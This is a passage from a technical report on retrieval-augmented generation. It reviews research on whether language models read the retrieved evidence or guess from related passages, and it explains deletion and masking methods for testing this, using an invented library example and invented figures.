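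Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to predict whether an answer is wrong. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a chosen threshold. The researchers chose this over declining to answer whenever the passages are insufficient, which would discard many correct answers.

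Using the sufficiency label together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy on the questions answered by 2–10 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA, when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On MuSiQue, the label did not improve Gemma's accuracy. Training two small models on examples that included "I don't know" did not make them decline to answer more often than before.

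This method targets accuracy, so it counts a correct guess as a success. A system could improve its score by learning when its guesses tend to be right, but that would not help a user who wants the source to contain the answer. Some systems use small raters to decide whether to answer, which is closer to what that user needs.

### Commercial products and missing facts

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial RAG products on questions that the supplied documents could not answer. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and gave the same collection to all three products. They later found that 18 of the documents did not state the fact they had been collected for. These 18 are nearby passages in the strict sense, and they were included by accident, as they would be in a company's files. The researchers asked each product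 the 18 questions three times.

| Product | Answered, of 54 trials | Correct, of those answered | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 | 33 | 96.8% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | 94.8% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 86.6% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy and almost never declined, although its prompt included instructions for declining. The other two differ by only one question, four to three. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they released their logs, and their product did not rank first on their main score.

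That score gives +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a system is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of $p-4(1-p)$, so it should answer only if $p$ is at least 0.8. Answering "Calder" at 60% confidence has an expected score of −1. OpenAI beat Gemini on this score despite its lower accuracy, because it gave fewer wrong answers. The researchers also gave −4 for any answer to the 18 questions, even a correct one, which widened OpenAI's lead from about 0.02 to 0.07 points per question.

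They attribute the correct answers to the models' memory, but the test cannot establish that, because the documents were on the right topics and may have made some answers easy to guess.

Outside the 18 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's 64 wrong answers cited sources, and all 70 of Gemini's wrong answers had retrieved text attached. OpenAI's product did not provide comparable data. Gemini attached text to nearly all its answers, right or wrong, so users could not tell whether an answer was right by whether it had a source.

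### Looking at individual steps

A multi-hop answer can combine a supported fact with a guess, and a single label for the whole answer hides this. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones. Three small or older models answered each smaller question from the passages only, from the passages and general knowledge, and without passages. The researchers labelled the evidence "overridden" if the retriever had found relevant text but the model succeeded only when it could use its own knowledge. Evidence was overridden for 28.4% of the smaller questions in medicine and 42.3% in HotpotQA. The retriever found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively, so the researchers conclude that ignored evidence is a much bigger problem than failed retrieval.

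Their own example casts doubt on this. One of the smaller questions asks which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The best passage scored 0.82 for similarity, but no passage supported the answer "Billy Vessels", and the model declined to answer when it could use only the passages. If no passage names the player, the model had no evidence to override and was right to decline. The similarity score can't show whether a passage contains the answer, because it measures only whether the topic matches. The "overridden" group therefore probably includes both cases where the model ignored evidence and cases where the passages were only related to the question, and these need opposite remedies.

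In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before giving an answer. Human annotators marked whether each step in 437 pieces of reasoning was faithful to the supplied text. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The researchers had picked cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so this is not the rate for ordinary use.

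Some of the steps are openly guesses from context. When asked about the place where the film director Mario Bava died, a model wrote that the references did not give it. It then chose Rome because the film was Italian and the only Polish embassy in the references was there. In another case, a model had to find the main airport of the city where a footballer's team was based. It filled a gap in the passages with its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda.

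An unfaithful step may not have produced the answer, though. In one example, the model misread an argument about fraud, corrected itself in the next step and answered correctly. Written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced the answer.

### Correct answers with sufficient passages

The same uncertainty applies to answers that pass the test. "Calder" counts as supported whenever the council minutes are among the passages, even if the model relied on the biography.

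Comparing the two groups does not show why the model answered as it did either. GPT-4o was right on 83.4% of MuSiQue questions with sufficient passages and 61.4% of those without, but missing evidence may not explain the whole 22-point gap. Questions for which a retriever fails to find sufficient passages also tend to involve obscure subjects or more steps, so the model might have done worse on them with any passages. Sorting can establish how often answers lack support, but to find out what caused an answer, a tester has to keep the question the same and change the passages.

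## What happens when more documents are added

If a system answers "Calder" because the retriever returned only her biography, the obvious remedy is to retrieve more documents. The council minutes that name the library's designer might rank twelfth, in which case keeping the top 20 passages instead of the top 5 would include them.

The other extra passages give the model more text to search, so it may be less likely to use the minutes. Many of them will also be nearby passages, such as an obituary of Calder or a guide to the town's architecture, and these can make one answer look more likely without stating the fact.

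### A formula for the trade-off

Let $r$ be the chance that the retriever returns the deciding sentence, $u$ the chance that the model uses it when it is there, and $g$ the chance of a correct answer when the model does not use it. (The letters $r$ and $u$ had other meanings in earlier sections.) If answers based on the deciding sentence are always right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,u + (1 - r\,u)\,g$$

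The first term represents reading and the second guessing. For simplicity, $g$ also covers memory and chance, and a question the model declines to answer counts as a failure. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| | 5 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| $r$, deciding sentence retrieved | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| $u$, used if retrieved | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| $g$, correct otherwise | 0.40 | 0.45 |
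| Correct by reading, per 1,000 questions | 480 | 465 |
| Correct by guessing, per 1,000 questions | 208 | 241 |
| Accuracy | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Share of correct answers that were read | 70% | 66% |

The model read fewer answers with 20 documents than with 5, and the whole gain in accuracy came from guessing. A tester who saw only the accuracy would miss this and choose 20 documents. Reading would have increased only if $u$ had stayed above 0.64, because 0.75 × 0.64 is the original 0.48.

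Better reading also adds little to accuracy when guesses are usually correct. If a guess is correct with probability $g$, reading the answer instead of guessing it raises the chance of a correct answer by only $1-g$.

Extra documents can push $g$ either way. More passages about Calder raise it if she designed the library and lower it if Pell did.

For a multi-hop question, $r$ is the chance of retrieving every fact the answer needs, which can be much lower than the chance of retrieving at least one. If a question needs three facts and the retriever has an independent 60% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 94% of the time but all three only 22% of the time.

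### Early experiments with related and random passages

Researchers have noticed that related passages can do more harm than unrelated ones. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five models questions from Natural Questions along with different kinds of documents. The table shows the exact match scores, in percent, for three of the models.

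| Documents supplied | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 33.4 | 16.6 |
| Closely related, without the answer | 21.6 | 16.2 | 9.4 |
| Random, without the answer | 34.4 | 24.8 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval results | 43.6 | 39.4 | 33.4 |
| Containing the answer | 53.6 | 50.0 | 48.6 |

Adding related documents that do not contain the answer lowered GPT-4's score by 13 points compared with giving it no documents, while adding random documents barely lowered it. In both cases $r$ is close to zero, so the score is almost equal to $g$.

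This $g$ is probably too low for ordinary retrieval because of how the researchers sorted the documents. They sorted by whether a document contained a correct answer, so a document like the Calder biography would be in the last row, not in the related group. The related group therefore lacks the documents most likely to prompt a correct guess, and the correct answers in the last row may include guesses as well as answers read from the documents.

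When Ren and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents, scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell at a point that differed between models. Scores also rose with more documents when every document contained the answer, so a higher chance of retrieving the answer cannot be the only reason. Repetition may help a model notice a correct statement, but it also makes the correct name more prominent, which helps a model that is guessing.

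In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) tested an older kind of model that processes each passage separately, so the order of the passages makes no difference. They started with a passage known to support the answer and added one to four others. Adding random passages changed 1–2% of the answers that had been correct, while adding related passages without the answer changed 8–16%.

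They then fed the model its top 100 retrieved passages one at a time. With all 100, it scored an exact match of 52.5%. Stopping at the best point for each question would have raised the score to 62.3%. That is a generous upper bound, because it allows up to 100 attempts at each question and counts the question as correct if any attempt succeeds, even by luck.

A separate analysis covered 1,091 cases in which a new passage had turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. In 68% of these cases, the incorrect answer appeared in the new passage. One would expect this if the model had picked up a plausible name from a nearby passage.

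Some of the apparent harm came from problems with the dataset, however. The researchers read 100 such cases and found these problems in 51, such as correct answers marked wrong because they were worded differently. Harmful passages were also hard to recognise. Three classifiers trained to separate them from helpful ones were right 74–76% of the time, slightly less than the 77% they would have scored by labelling every passage "helpful".

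*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) included the passage known to contain the answer in every prompt, which fixes $r$ at 1. Llama 2 7B answered 56% of questions correctly with that passage alone. Adding one related passage without the answer reduced accuracy to 43–46%, depending on the order of the two passages. With 18 such passages, accuracy was 38% when the answer passage was next to the question and 18% when it was in the middle.

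A model can also fail to use the sentence that states the answer when it has only one passage to read. For example, one model was asked who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The passage stated that Solo had won it from Lando Calrissian, but the model answered "Han Solo".

Random passages lowered accuracy less than related ones did, and in some arrangements they raised it. With 14 random passages and the answer passage next to the question, Llama 2's accuracy rose to 59%. The researchers suggest that the extra text may affect how the model distributes its attention, but they have no full theory.

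Their test of ordinary keyword retrieval is closer to real use. As the number of passages grew from one to ten, the share of questions whose passages contained the answer string rose from 30% to 67%, but accuracy rose only from 20% to 24%. Even if every correct answer came from one of those questions, the model's success rate on them fell from 68% to 37%. Part of that fall may be due to passages that contain the answer string without stating the fact, so $u$ may have fallen less.

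The models in this experiment had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Passages that prompt an answer

A year later, an overlapping team measured how strongly each passage prompts a model to answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, told a model to answer question $q$ from passage $p$ or to decline if $p$ did not contain the answer. For a passage without the answer, they defined its distracting effect as

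$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{model declines} \mid q, p)$$

This score comes close to measuring guessing from context. A score of 0.9 means the model would answer nine times out of ten when given a passage that does not contain the answer. The score doesn't show whether the answers are right, and the model may also answer from memory.

The researchers used questions from three datasets and called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8. With embedding-based retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. The retrievers that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting ones, presumably because a passage that almost answers the question is similar to one that does.

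Most of the strongest distractors were near the top of the ranking, and passages further down had scores close to zero. Keeping the list of passages short therefore gives limited protection against guessing. In the library example, the Calder biography would probably be in the top five. Increasing the list from 10 passages to 50 would mostly add text that doesn't prompt an answer, although the model would still have to search through it.

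To measure how much distractors reduce accuracy, the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B one relevant passage and four others. When all four were weak distractors, the model answered 79–83% of questions correctly. Replacing one of them with a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on average, and by more when the hard distractor came last. A relevant passage also had the most effect at the beginning or end of the list.

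When the team tried to put the best passages from real retrieval results in the best positions, none of the orderings did significantly better than shuffling. The top-ranked passages include both the relevant ones and the strongest distractors, so a favourable position helps both.

### Weak retrievers, strong retrievers and full context windows

Whether another document helps depends on how good the first ones are. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) gave one to five documents to models small enough to run on a phone. With BM25, a keyword method and the weakest retriever tested, accuracy on Natural Questions kept rising up to five documents. With ColBERT, a stronger retriever, it peaked at about three. With the team's own retriever, the strongest, exact match fell from 34.3% with one document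 to 29.3% with five.

The researchers suggest an explanation based on signal and noise. If a strong retriever usually ranks the best document first, the others add little except more text to search. But when the first document often lacks the answer, the second and third may supply it. In the formula, $r$ has little room to grow with a strong retriever, so a fall in $u$ outweighs the gain.

Another comparison supports the theory. When the same answering model used ColBERT's documents, its score rose from 29.7% with one document to 33.3% with four, so it could use several documents when the ranking was less reliable. But it was trained on one to three documents at a time, which may have contributed to the decline at four and five. The models also had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may handle extra text better.

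The extreme case of adding documents is filling a model's whole context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 34 openly available models and 200 multiple-choice radiology questions.

| Text supplied | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
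| Context window filled with retrieved passages | 74.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% |
| Retrieval in several steps, summarised in a report | 78.1% |
| Short explanation written by a radiologist | 94.1% |

Filling the context window raised accuracy by half a point, well within the margin of error, and increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds. The radiologist's explanations raised accuracy far more, with a median length of only 32 words. That accuracy is an upper limit, since the radiologist knew the correct answers and wrote each explanation to justify them. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanations reduced accuracy only to 92.5%.

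The result for the full window may reflect a low $r$, meaning the retrieved passages seldom settled the question, or a low $u$, meaning the models failed to use passages that did. We cannot tell which from accuracy alone. Either way, a large amount of related text did not substitute for a sentence or two that addressed the question.

The multi-step method, which retrieved more, was about two points more accurate than standard retrieval. But the rate at which models consistently chose a wrong and clinically risky option rose from 5.7% to 8.0%, which was also the rate with no passages. Wind and colleagues did not test whether guessing from context caused the increase, but a report assembled from related material could plausibly make a wrong option look well supported.

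### The case that retrieval is the main problem

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that models often fail on questions that need several facts because the retriever does not deliver all of them. Their main test used questions about a collection of 609 news articles, each needing two to four facts from different articles. When the retriever returned ten passages, it found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

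They then compared ordinary retrieval with a condition in which the model received every article it needed plus 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total.

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | Right articles guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

These large gains show that models from 2025 could find and combine facts in a long text. The 20 extra articles did not overwhelm the model, contrary to what the early results with Llama 2 might suggest. Retrieving 200 passages, which made the two inputs similar in length, did not close the gap for any of the three models when they also had to cite their evidence.

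The comparison favours the second condition, though, because the 20 extra articles were a random sample from the rest of the collection. Random articles are less likely to prompt a wrong answer than the passages most similar to the question, which a retriever would select. The test also had only 50 questions, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that the two conditions drew on different pools of documents.

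A second test avoids the problem of different pools. The models answered questions about research papers using either 11 complete papers or passages retrieved from the same 11. Each of five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the complete papers than with the best retrieval method. One reason is that a passage on its own may not show which paper it comes from. The test was small, with 38 answerable questions.

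The news results also contain a sign of guessing. The retriever found all the listed facts for about 19% of questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. If both figures applied to the same questions, GPT-5 would have given at least 41 of its 60 correct answers per 100 questions without all the listed facts. Gemini 3 Flash would have given at least 25 of its 44 that way.

This estimate is rough. 19% of 50 is not a whole number, so the retrieval figure probably comes from the full set of 2,255 questions. Other passages may have stated the missing facts, and 37 of the 50 questions involved comparisons or the order of events, which may have few possible answers. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that poor retrieval and guessing occur together. When the retriever misses a fact, the model often answers anyway, and accuracy then understates how much the retriever missed.

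### Better evidence without clearly better answers

A system can remove passages that do not help answer the question instead of adding more. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, had a language model grade each passage from 0 to 3 for how well it supported an answer. In three standard collections, only 63%, 43% and 19% of the passages that earlier assessors had marked as relevant passed this test.

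The researchers then used the grades to filter the passages before the model answered. Human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep passages with useful evidence. But when two AI models evaluated the same answers, Qwen's ratings showed an improvement and Claude's showed essentially none.

The disagreement makes it hard to say what the filter achieved. Better evidence could have had an effect even if the answers did not improve. If a model was already guessing well, filtering could let it read many of the answers it had previously guessed correctly, and a judge who checked only correctness would see little change. The experiment does not show that this happened. Counting how many answers the passages supported before and after filtering would test it directly.

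### When more or better retrieval does help

Adding documents increases reading when it raises the product $r\,u$, that is, when the rise in $r$ more than makes up for any fall in $u$. This is most likely when the first few passages often miss the deciding sentence, as with the keyword retriever on a phone, or when the answer needs facts from several documents.

Adding more documents helps little once the retriever has found most of what it can find. In the 2025 experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage soon levelled off as the list grew, especially when a second model had re-ranked the results. Joren and colleagues found that longer contexts barely raised the share of questions with sufficient passages. Finding every fact can also take a great deal of text. In one of the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the retriever had to return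 920 passages, over a fifth of a million-character text, before it had both sentences the question required. Retrieving evidence also does not ensure that a model uses it, and search agents, covered below, rarely use what they retrieve.

Improving the retriever is usually safer than retrieving more passages, because it can raise $r$ without giving the model more text to search. With five passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51% of questions correctly using keyword search, 59% when a second model re-ranked the keyword results, and 68% using an embedding-based retriever. The better systems also returned more distracting passages, but the benefit of the extra relevant passages outweighed the harm.

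Retrieval also tends to help more when the model knows little. In tests by Ren and colleagues, embedding-based retrieval raised Llama 2's score on Natural Questions by about 17 points and GPT-4's by 9. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that GPT-4 could often answer from memory, retrieval lowered GPT-4's score from 75.8% to 69.0%. The researchers read cases in which retrieval had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and found that the model had often taken the wrong text from the documents.

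None of these comparisons measures $u$ directly. A team choosing between 5 and 20 documents can estimate it by removing the deciding sentences and running both versions again. If the 20-document version still has the same advantage, its extra correct answers did not come from reading those sentences.

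## Hiding the deciding sentence

A tester can check whether an answer depends on a sentence by hiding the sentence and asking the question again. Suppose the council minutes name Jonas Pell as the library's designer. If the model answers "Pell" with that line in its prompt but "Calder" without it, the answer "Pell" probably depended on the line.

A model that changes its answer when the deciding sentence is hidden may not have used that sentence. Hiding it also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text, and models sometimes change their answers for reasons like these. The tester therefore needs other versions of the prompt for comparison.

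### Five versions of the prompt

Suppose a tester has 100 questions for which the retrieved passages include the deciding sentence. The tester asks each question five times, using the same model and keeping the instructions as similar as possible. The scores below are invented.

| Version | What the model receives in the library example | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full passages | Council minutes, Calder biography, town history | 80 |
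| Deciding sentence hidden | The same text without the line that names the library's designer | 55 |
| Control sentence hidden | The same text without an equally long line about street lamps | 78 |
| Unrelated passages | Equally long texts about other subjects | 28 |
| No passages | The question alone | 30 |

Hiding the control sentence lowers the score from 80 to 78. The sentence is about street lamps, which have nothing to do with the question, so the 2-point drop comes from deleting text, whatever it says. Hiding the deciding sentence instead lowers the score to 55. The right baseline for this score is the 78 from the *control deletion*, because both versions have lost the same amount of text. So 23 correct answers depend on the deciding sentence (78 − 55).

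The version with the deciding sentence hidden still contains the biography and the town history, while the unrelated passages contain nothing on the subject. The difference between them is the contribution of the nearby text, which is 27 correct answers (55 − 28). The model gets the remaining 28 right with no useful text, through memory, chance or clues in the question itself. The parts add up to the full score:

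$$80 = 2 + 23 + 27 + 28$$

The last two versions differ by only 2 points, so irrelevant text in the prompt does little harm. A larger gap would suggest that the text distracts the model or that the instructions discourage it from using its memory.

A tester who ran only the first and last versions would find that retrieval adds 50 correct answers, but fewer than half of those depend on the deciding sentence.

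Some of the 27 answers that depend on nearby text may come from memory rather than guessing. A related passage can help the model retrieve a stored fact, or make it more likely to give a stored answer instead of declining to answer.

These figures are also net changes. Behind the drop from 78 to 55 there might be 27 answers that went from right to wrong and 4 that went from wrong to right. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other among $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

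$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For $b=27$, $c=4$ and $n=100$, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 13 to 33 points. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 20 to 26 points.

When the deciding sentence is hidden, the model misses 45 questions. It also helps to record how many of these it declines to answer and how many it answers with a wrong name.

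### Needing a sentence and using it

If a model gives the same answer when the deciding sentence is hidden, it did not need that sentence to reach the answer, but it may still have used the sentence when it was visible.

Suppose Calder did design the library, and the retriever returns both the minutes and the biography. A careful model finds the line in the minutes and answers "Calder". When the tester hides that line, the same model guesses "Calder" from the biography. The model used the line the first time, even though it could have given the same answer without it.

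The drop in accuracy when the deciding sentences are hidden can greatly understate how often a model reads them. In the town where Calder designed 85 of the 100 public buildings, a model might read every deciding sentence correctly and answer "Calder" only when there is none. It would get 100 questions right with the sentences and 85 without them, a drop of only 15, even though it read all 100 sentences.

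A rough correction is possible with the earlier formula for accuracy, where $u$ is the chance that the model uses an available deciding sentence and $g$ is its accuracy otherwise. With the sentence always in the prompt ($r=1$), accuracy is $u+(1-u)g$. With the sentence hidden, it is $g$. The difference is $u(1-g)$, so

$$u=\frac{A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{hidden}}}{1-A_{\text{hidden}}}=\frac{0.78-0.55}{1-0.55}\approx 0.51$$

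where $A$ is the accuracy in each version. In other words, the model missed 45 questions when the sentence was hidden, and having the sentence gained it 23 of those, about half.

The correction assumes that the model used the sentence just as often on the 55 questions it could answer without it. It may have used it less often on those, because an obvious guess might stop a model from looking further, or more often, because a model might find a statement more easily when it already expects what the statement says. Without the assumption, the model used the sentence for at least 23 of its 78 correct answers and possibly for all of them. The next section covers editing the sentence to state another answer, which can narrow that range. The same caution applies to answers that stay unchanged when SELD, a method covered later, deletes sentences.

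The test is most sensitive when the likely guess is wrong. For the 15 buildings that Calder did not design, a model that uses the passage gives the right name and one that guesses answers "Calder", so the tester can easily tell them apart even before hiding anything. A test set made up mostly of such questions will show a larger effect for the same model.

### When the evidence is still there

Hiding one sentence may leave the fact in the prompt. A newspaper report among the passages might repeat what the minutes say, or two other sentences might together imply it, such as "Calder designed every building on Marlow Street" and "the library stands on Marlow Street". The sentence after the hidden one can also reveal the fact, for example if it begins "Her plans for the reading room". The tester has to hide every statement of the fact and then check that the remaining text is not sufficient context.

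A search for the answer string will miss some of these statements, because a text can refer to the same person or thing in several ways. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, replaced the full answer wherever it occurred in 829 texts and then searched for variants. They found that 96 texts (11.6%) still contained part of the answer or a short form of it, such as "Scott" where the full answer was "Ridley Scott". Some of these were false alarms, such as "school" where the answer was "High school". But the search covered only simple variants, so it would have missed a description like "the director of *Alien*".

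If the deciding set for a multi-hop question has two sentences, the model may be able to fill in either one when it has the other. Jain and Vedam (2026) tested this in *CUE-R* on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.21 on average, and removing the other lowered it by 0.19. Removing both lowered it by 0.49, more than the two separate losses combined.

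For 7 of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. One of these questions asked for the name of a book series. The model could identify it from an article on the *Animorphs* series or from one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, a book in the series. With both articles removed, it named a different series. A tester who removed only one passage at a time would have concluded that the model needed neither. For multi-hop questions, the tester should hide each fact separately and also hide them all together.

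### Early tests on multi-hop questions

Researchers first developed tests of this kind to find out whether models combine facts. In one example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. One paragraph gives 1947 as the start of the Cold War, and another gives 1947 as the year India became independent. If no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without looking up when the Cold War began.

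*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a probe called DiRe to measure how many answers a model could reach this way. Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, two of which supported the answer. The probe ran the model once without the first supporting paragraph and once without the second, and took whichever answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was right, the model could have succeeded without connecting the two facts.

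XLNet, a strong model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on the original questions, and the probe accounted for all but 17.5 points of that. For a much simpler and older model, the probe left about the same number of points unaccounted for, so XLNet's higher score came almost entirely from questions that a model could answer without combining the facts.

To check the probe, the researchers trained a model that could process only one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, which is the expected result for a model that cannot connect paragraphs.

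The remaining 17.5 points probably underestimate how much XLNet combined facts. The probe gives the model two chances at each question, and it counts the model's prior knowledge as a shortcut, which the researchers acknowledge is unfair. They also warn that a model may behave differently with part of the text than with all of it. Like any test that removes evidence, the probe shows what XLNet could do without one of the facts, but XLNet might still have used both when it had them.

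The same team then made the questions harder to answer by shortcut. A model now also had to recognise when one of the two supporting paragraphs was missing, and it got no credit for a correct answer if it failed to do so. In an early use of control deletion, the researchers removed an unrelated paragraph from the complete version so that its greater length would not reveal that it was complete. Even when trained to exploit shortcuts, XLNet could use them to reach an F1 of only 40.7 on the new task, down from 59.8.

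Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, used deletion to train a model instead of testing it. Their method needs to know which sentences support an answer, and paying people to mark them is expensive. So they let the model's own confidence identify them. For a question $Q$, a passage $D$ and a correct answer $A$, the effect of deleting the sentence $S_i$ is

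$$\Delta P_{S_i}=P(A\mid Q,D)-P(A\mid Q,D\setminus S_i)$$

where $D\setminus S_i$ is the passage without that sentence. A large drop in confidence suggests that the sentence is evidence. The software combined this with the opposite measurement, how much confidence rose when it added the sentence to a small set, and built up a set of at most five sentences. On the training questions, these sets included 87% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, but 39% of the sentences in them were ones the annotators had not marked.

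The team also trained the model not to be confident about passages that contained the answer string without the full evidence. Some consisted only of the sentence with the answer, and others padded that sentence with irrelevant text. Both kinds are nearby passages in this report's terms.

The training made the model guess much less. Given a single paragraph, which in HotpotQA is not supposed to contain all the evidence, an ordinary model still had an F1 of 68.7, while the newly trained one had 32.6. Given pairs of paragraphs, the new model scored higher than the ordinary one, 68.1 to 62.0. The gap was wider, 41.7 to 30.1, on 1,653 harder questions that the ordinary model had failed to answer from one paragraph.

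Some of that improvement came from familiarity with pairs of paragraphs, since the ordinary model had trained only on single ones. When the researchers removed the evidence examples from their best version's training, F1 fell by 3.8 points on both sets of questions, which is a better estimate of what the examples contributed.

### Hiding only the words of the answer

A simpler test leaves the deciding sentence in place and hides only the answer string. Li and colleagues used it to study systems in which one model condenses the retrieved passages and another, often smaller, model answers from the condensed text. On questions where the condensed text contained the answer string, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 rose from 24 with the original passages to 54 with the condensed text on HotpotQA, and from 18 to 62 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

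Developers usually explain such gains by saying that condensing produces clearer and better organised evidence. But the condensed text also contained the answer string for about 80% of questions, usually in a text of well under a hundred words, where it is hard to miss. To separate the two explanations, the researchers edited the condensed text in four ways:

- They replaced every occurrence of the answer string with a marker, the word MASK in square brackets.
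- As a control, they replaced a random stretch of other text, with the same number of words, with the same marker.
- Where the answer string was missing, they added it at the start, in the form "Note: Calder."
- Where it was missing, they added it in the middle, between two sentences.

They ran these edits in twelve set-ups, combining four pairings of model and dataset with three ways of condensing the text. Each set-up started from 1,000 questions. The table shows the change in F1, in points, for the simplest way of condensing. It includes only questions where both the original passages and the condensed text contained the answer string.

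| Answering model and dataset | Answer string replaced | Control text replaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −40.7 | −12.5 | −28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | −44.9 | −12.6 | −32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, HotpotQA | −37.1 | +3.9 | −41.0 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −65.3 | −1.2 | −64.1 |

Across all twelve set-ups, replacing the answer string lowered scores by 28 to 64 points more than the control edit did. Without the control, the loss for Qwen2.5-7B would have looked more than 12 points larger. The condensed texts were so short that the random stretch of words changed in the control edit was probably often part of the evidence. In a separate run with the same model and datasets, however, the control edit lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points, so its effect is less certain than the main result.

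The researchers conclude that clearer evidence cannot explain most of the gain from condensing. The size of the loss without the answer string supports this less than it seems to. GLM-4.7 lost the most, even though condensing the passages had not helped it (F1 was 73.7 before and 72.1 after). The loss therefore measures how much a model depends on finding the answer's words in its prompt, not how much of an improvement those words explain.

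Adding the answer string had much less effect than removing it. At the start of the text, the added string raised F1 in ten of the twelve set-ups, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. In the middle, it lowered F1 in nine of the twelve, and the changes ranged from −13.3 to +5.5 points. These were different questions, on which condensing had failed to bring out the answer, and they may have been harder. But if the name alone were enough, "Note: Calder." should have helped more. A bare name is not evidence that Calder designed anything, and in the middle of a text it interrupts the passage.

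This experiment cannot separate reading from guessing, because hiding the answer string harms both. Without the name, the line in the minutes no longer identifies who drew the plans, so a model that reads cannot find the answer there. The name also disappears from every page of the Calder biography, so a model that guesses loses its best clue. Hiding the deciding sentence instead would leave the biography intact and harm only the model that reads.

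### What to put in the gap

The word that replaces the hidden text can change the result. In an older form of this test, researchers replaced the answer string in the condensed text with the MASK marker and compared the score with the score on the original passages. They attributed any gain that remained after masking to clearer evidence, and any gain that disappeared to the answer string.

Li and colleagues repeated this test with Qwen2.5-7B and five different replacements. The table shows how much F1 changed from its level with the original passages.

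| Replacement for the answer string | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| The word MASK in square brackets | −3.98 | +4.12 |
| The word REMOVED in square brackets | −8.85 | −4.31 |
| "the answer was removed" | −6.67 | −6.36 |
| "thing" | −9.07 | −7.81 |
| Three hash signs | −6.59 | −3.33 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a researcher who used only the usual marker would have concluded that clearer evidence is worth about 4 points, while one who used any of the other four replacements would have concluded the opposite. Variants of the answer left in the texts do not explain the 4 points, because the figure rose to 5.2 when the researchers excluded the 96 texts that still contained one.

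The MASK marker may prompt the model to fill in the blank. Training data contains many fill-in-the-blank exercises, and a sentence like "(blank) drew the plans for the Marlow Street library" shows that the missing words name the designer. "Thing drew the plans" gives the same information but is more likely to confuse the model.

Comparing the edit with a control edit that contains the same marker removes most of this problem, but not all of it, because a marker in the answer's place may affect the model differently from one elsewhere. A tester who hides a whole sentence can avoid markers by deleting the sentence and deleting an equally long one in the control. If a marker is necessary, the tester should try several and check that the results agree.

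It also helps to run the unedited prompt twice, because a tester could otherwise mistake variation between runs for an effect of hiding. Li and colleagues did this by including texts that the software had left unchanged because they did not contain the answer. For the typical question the score was identical both times, but answers to yes/no questions on HotpotQA sometimes varied.

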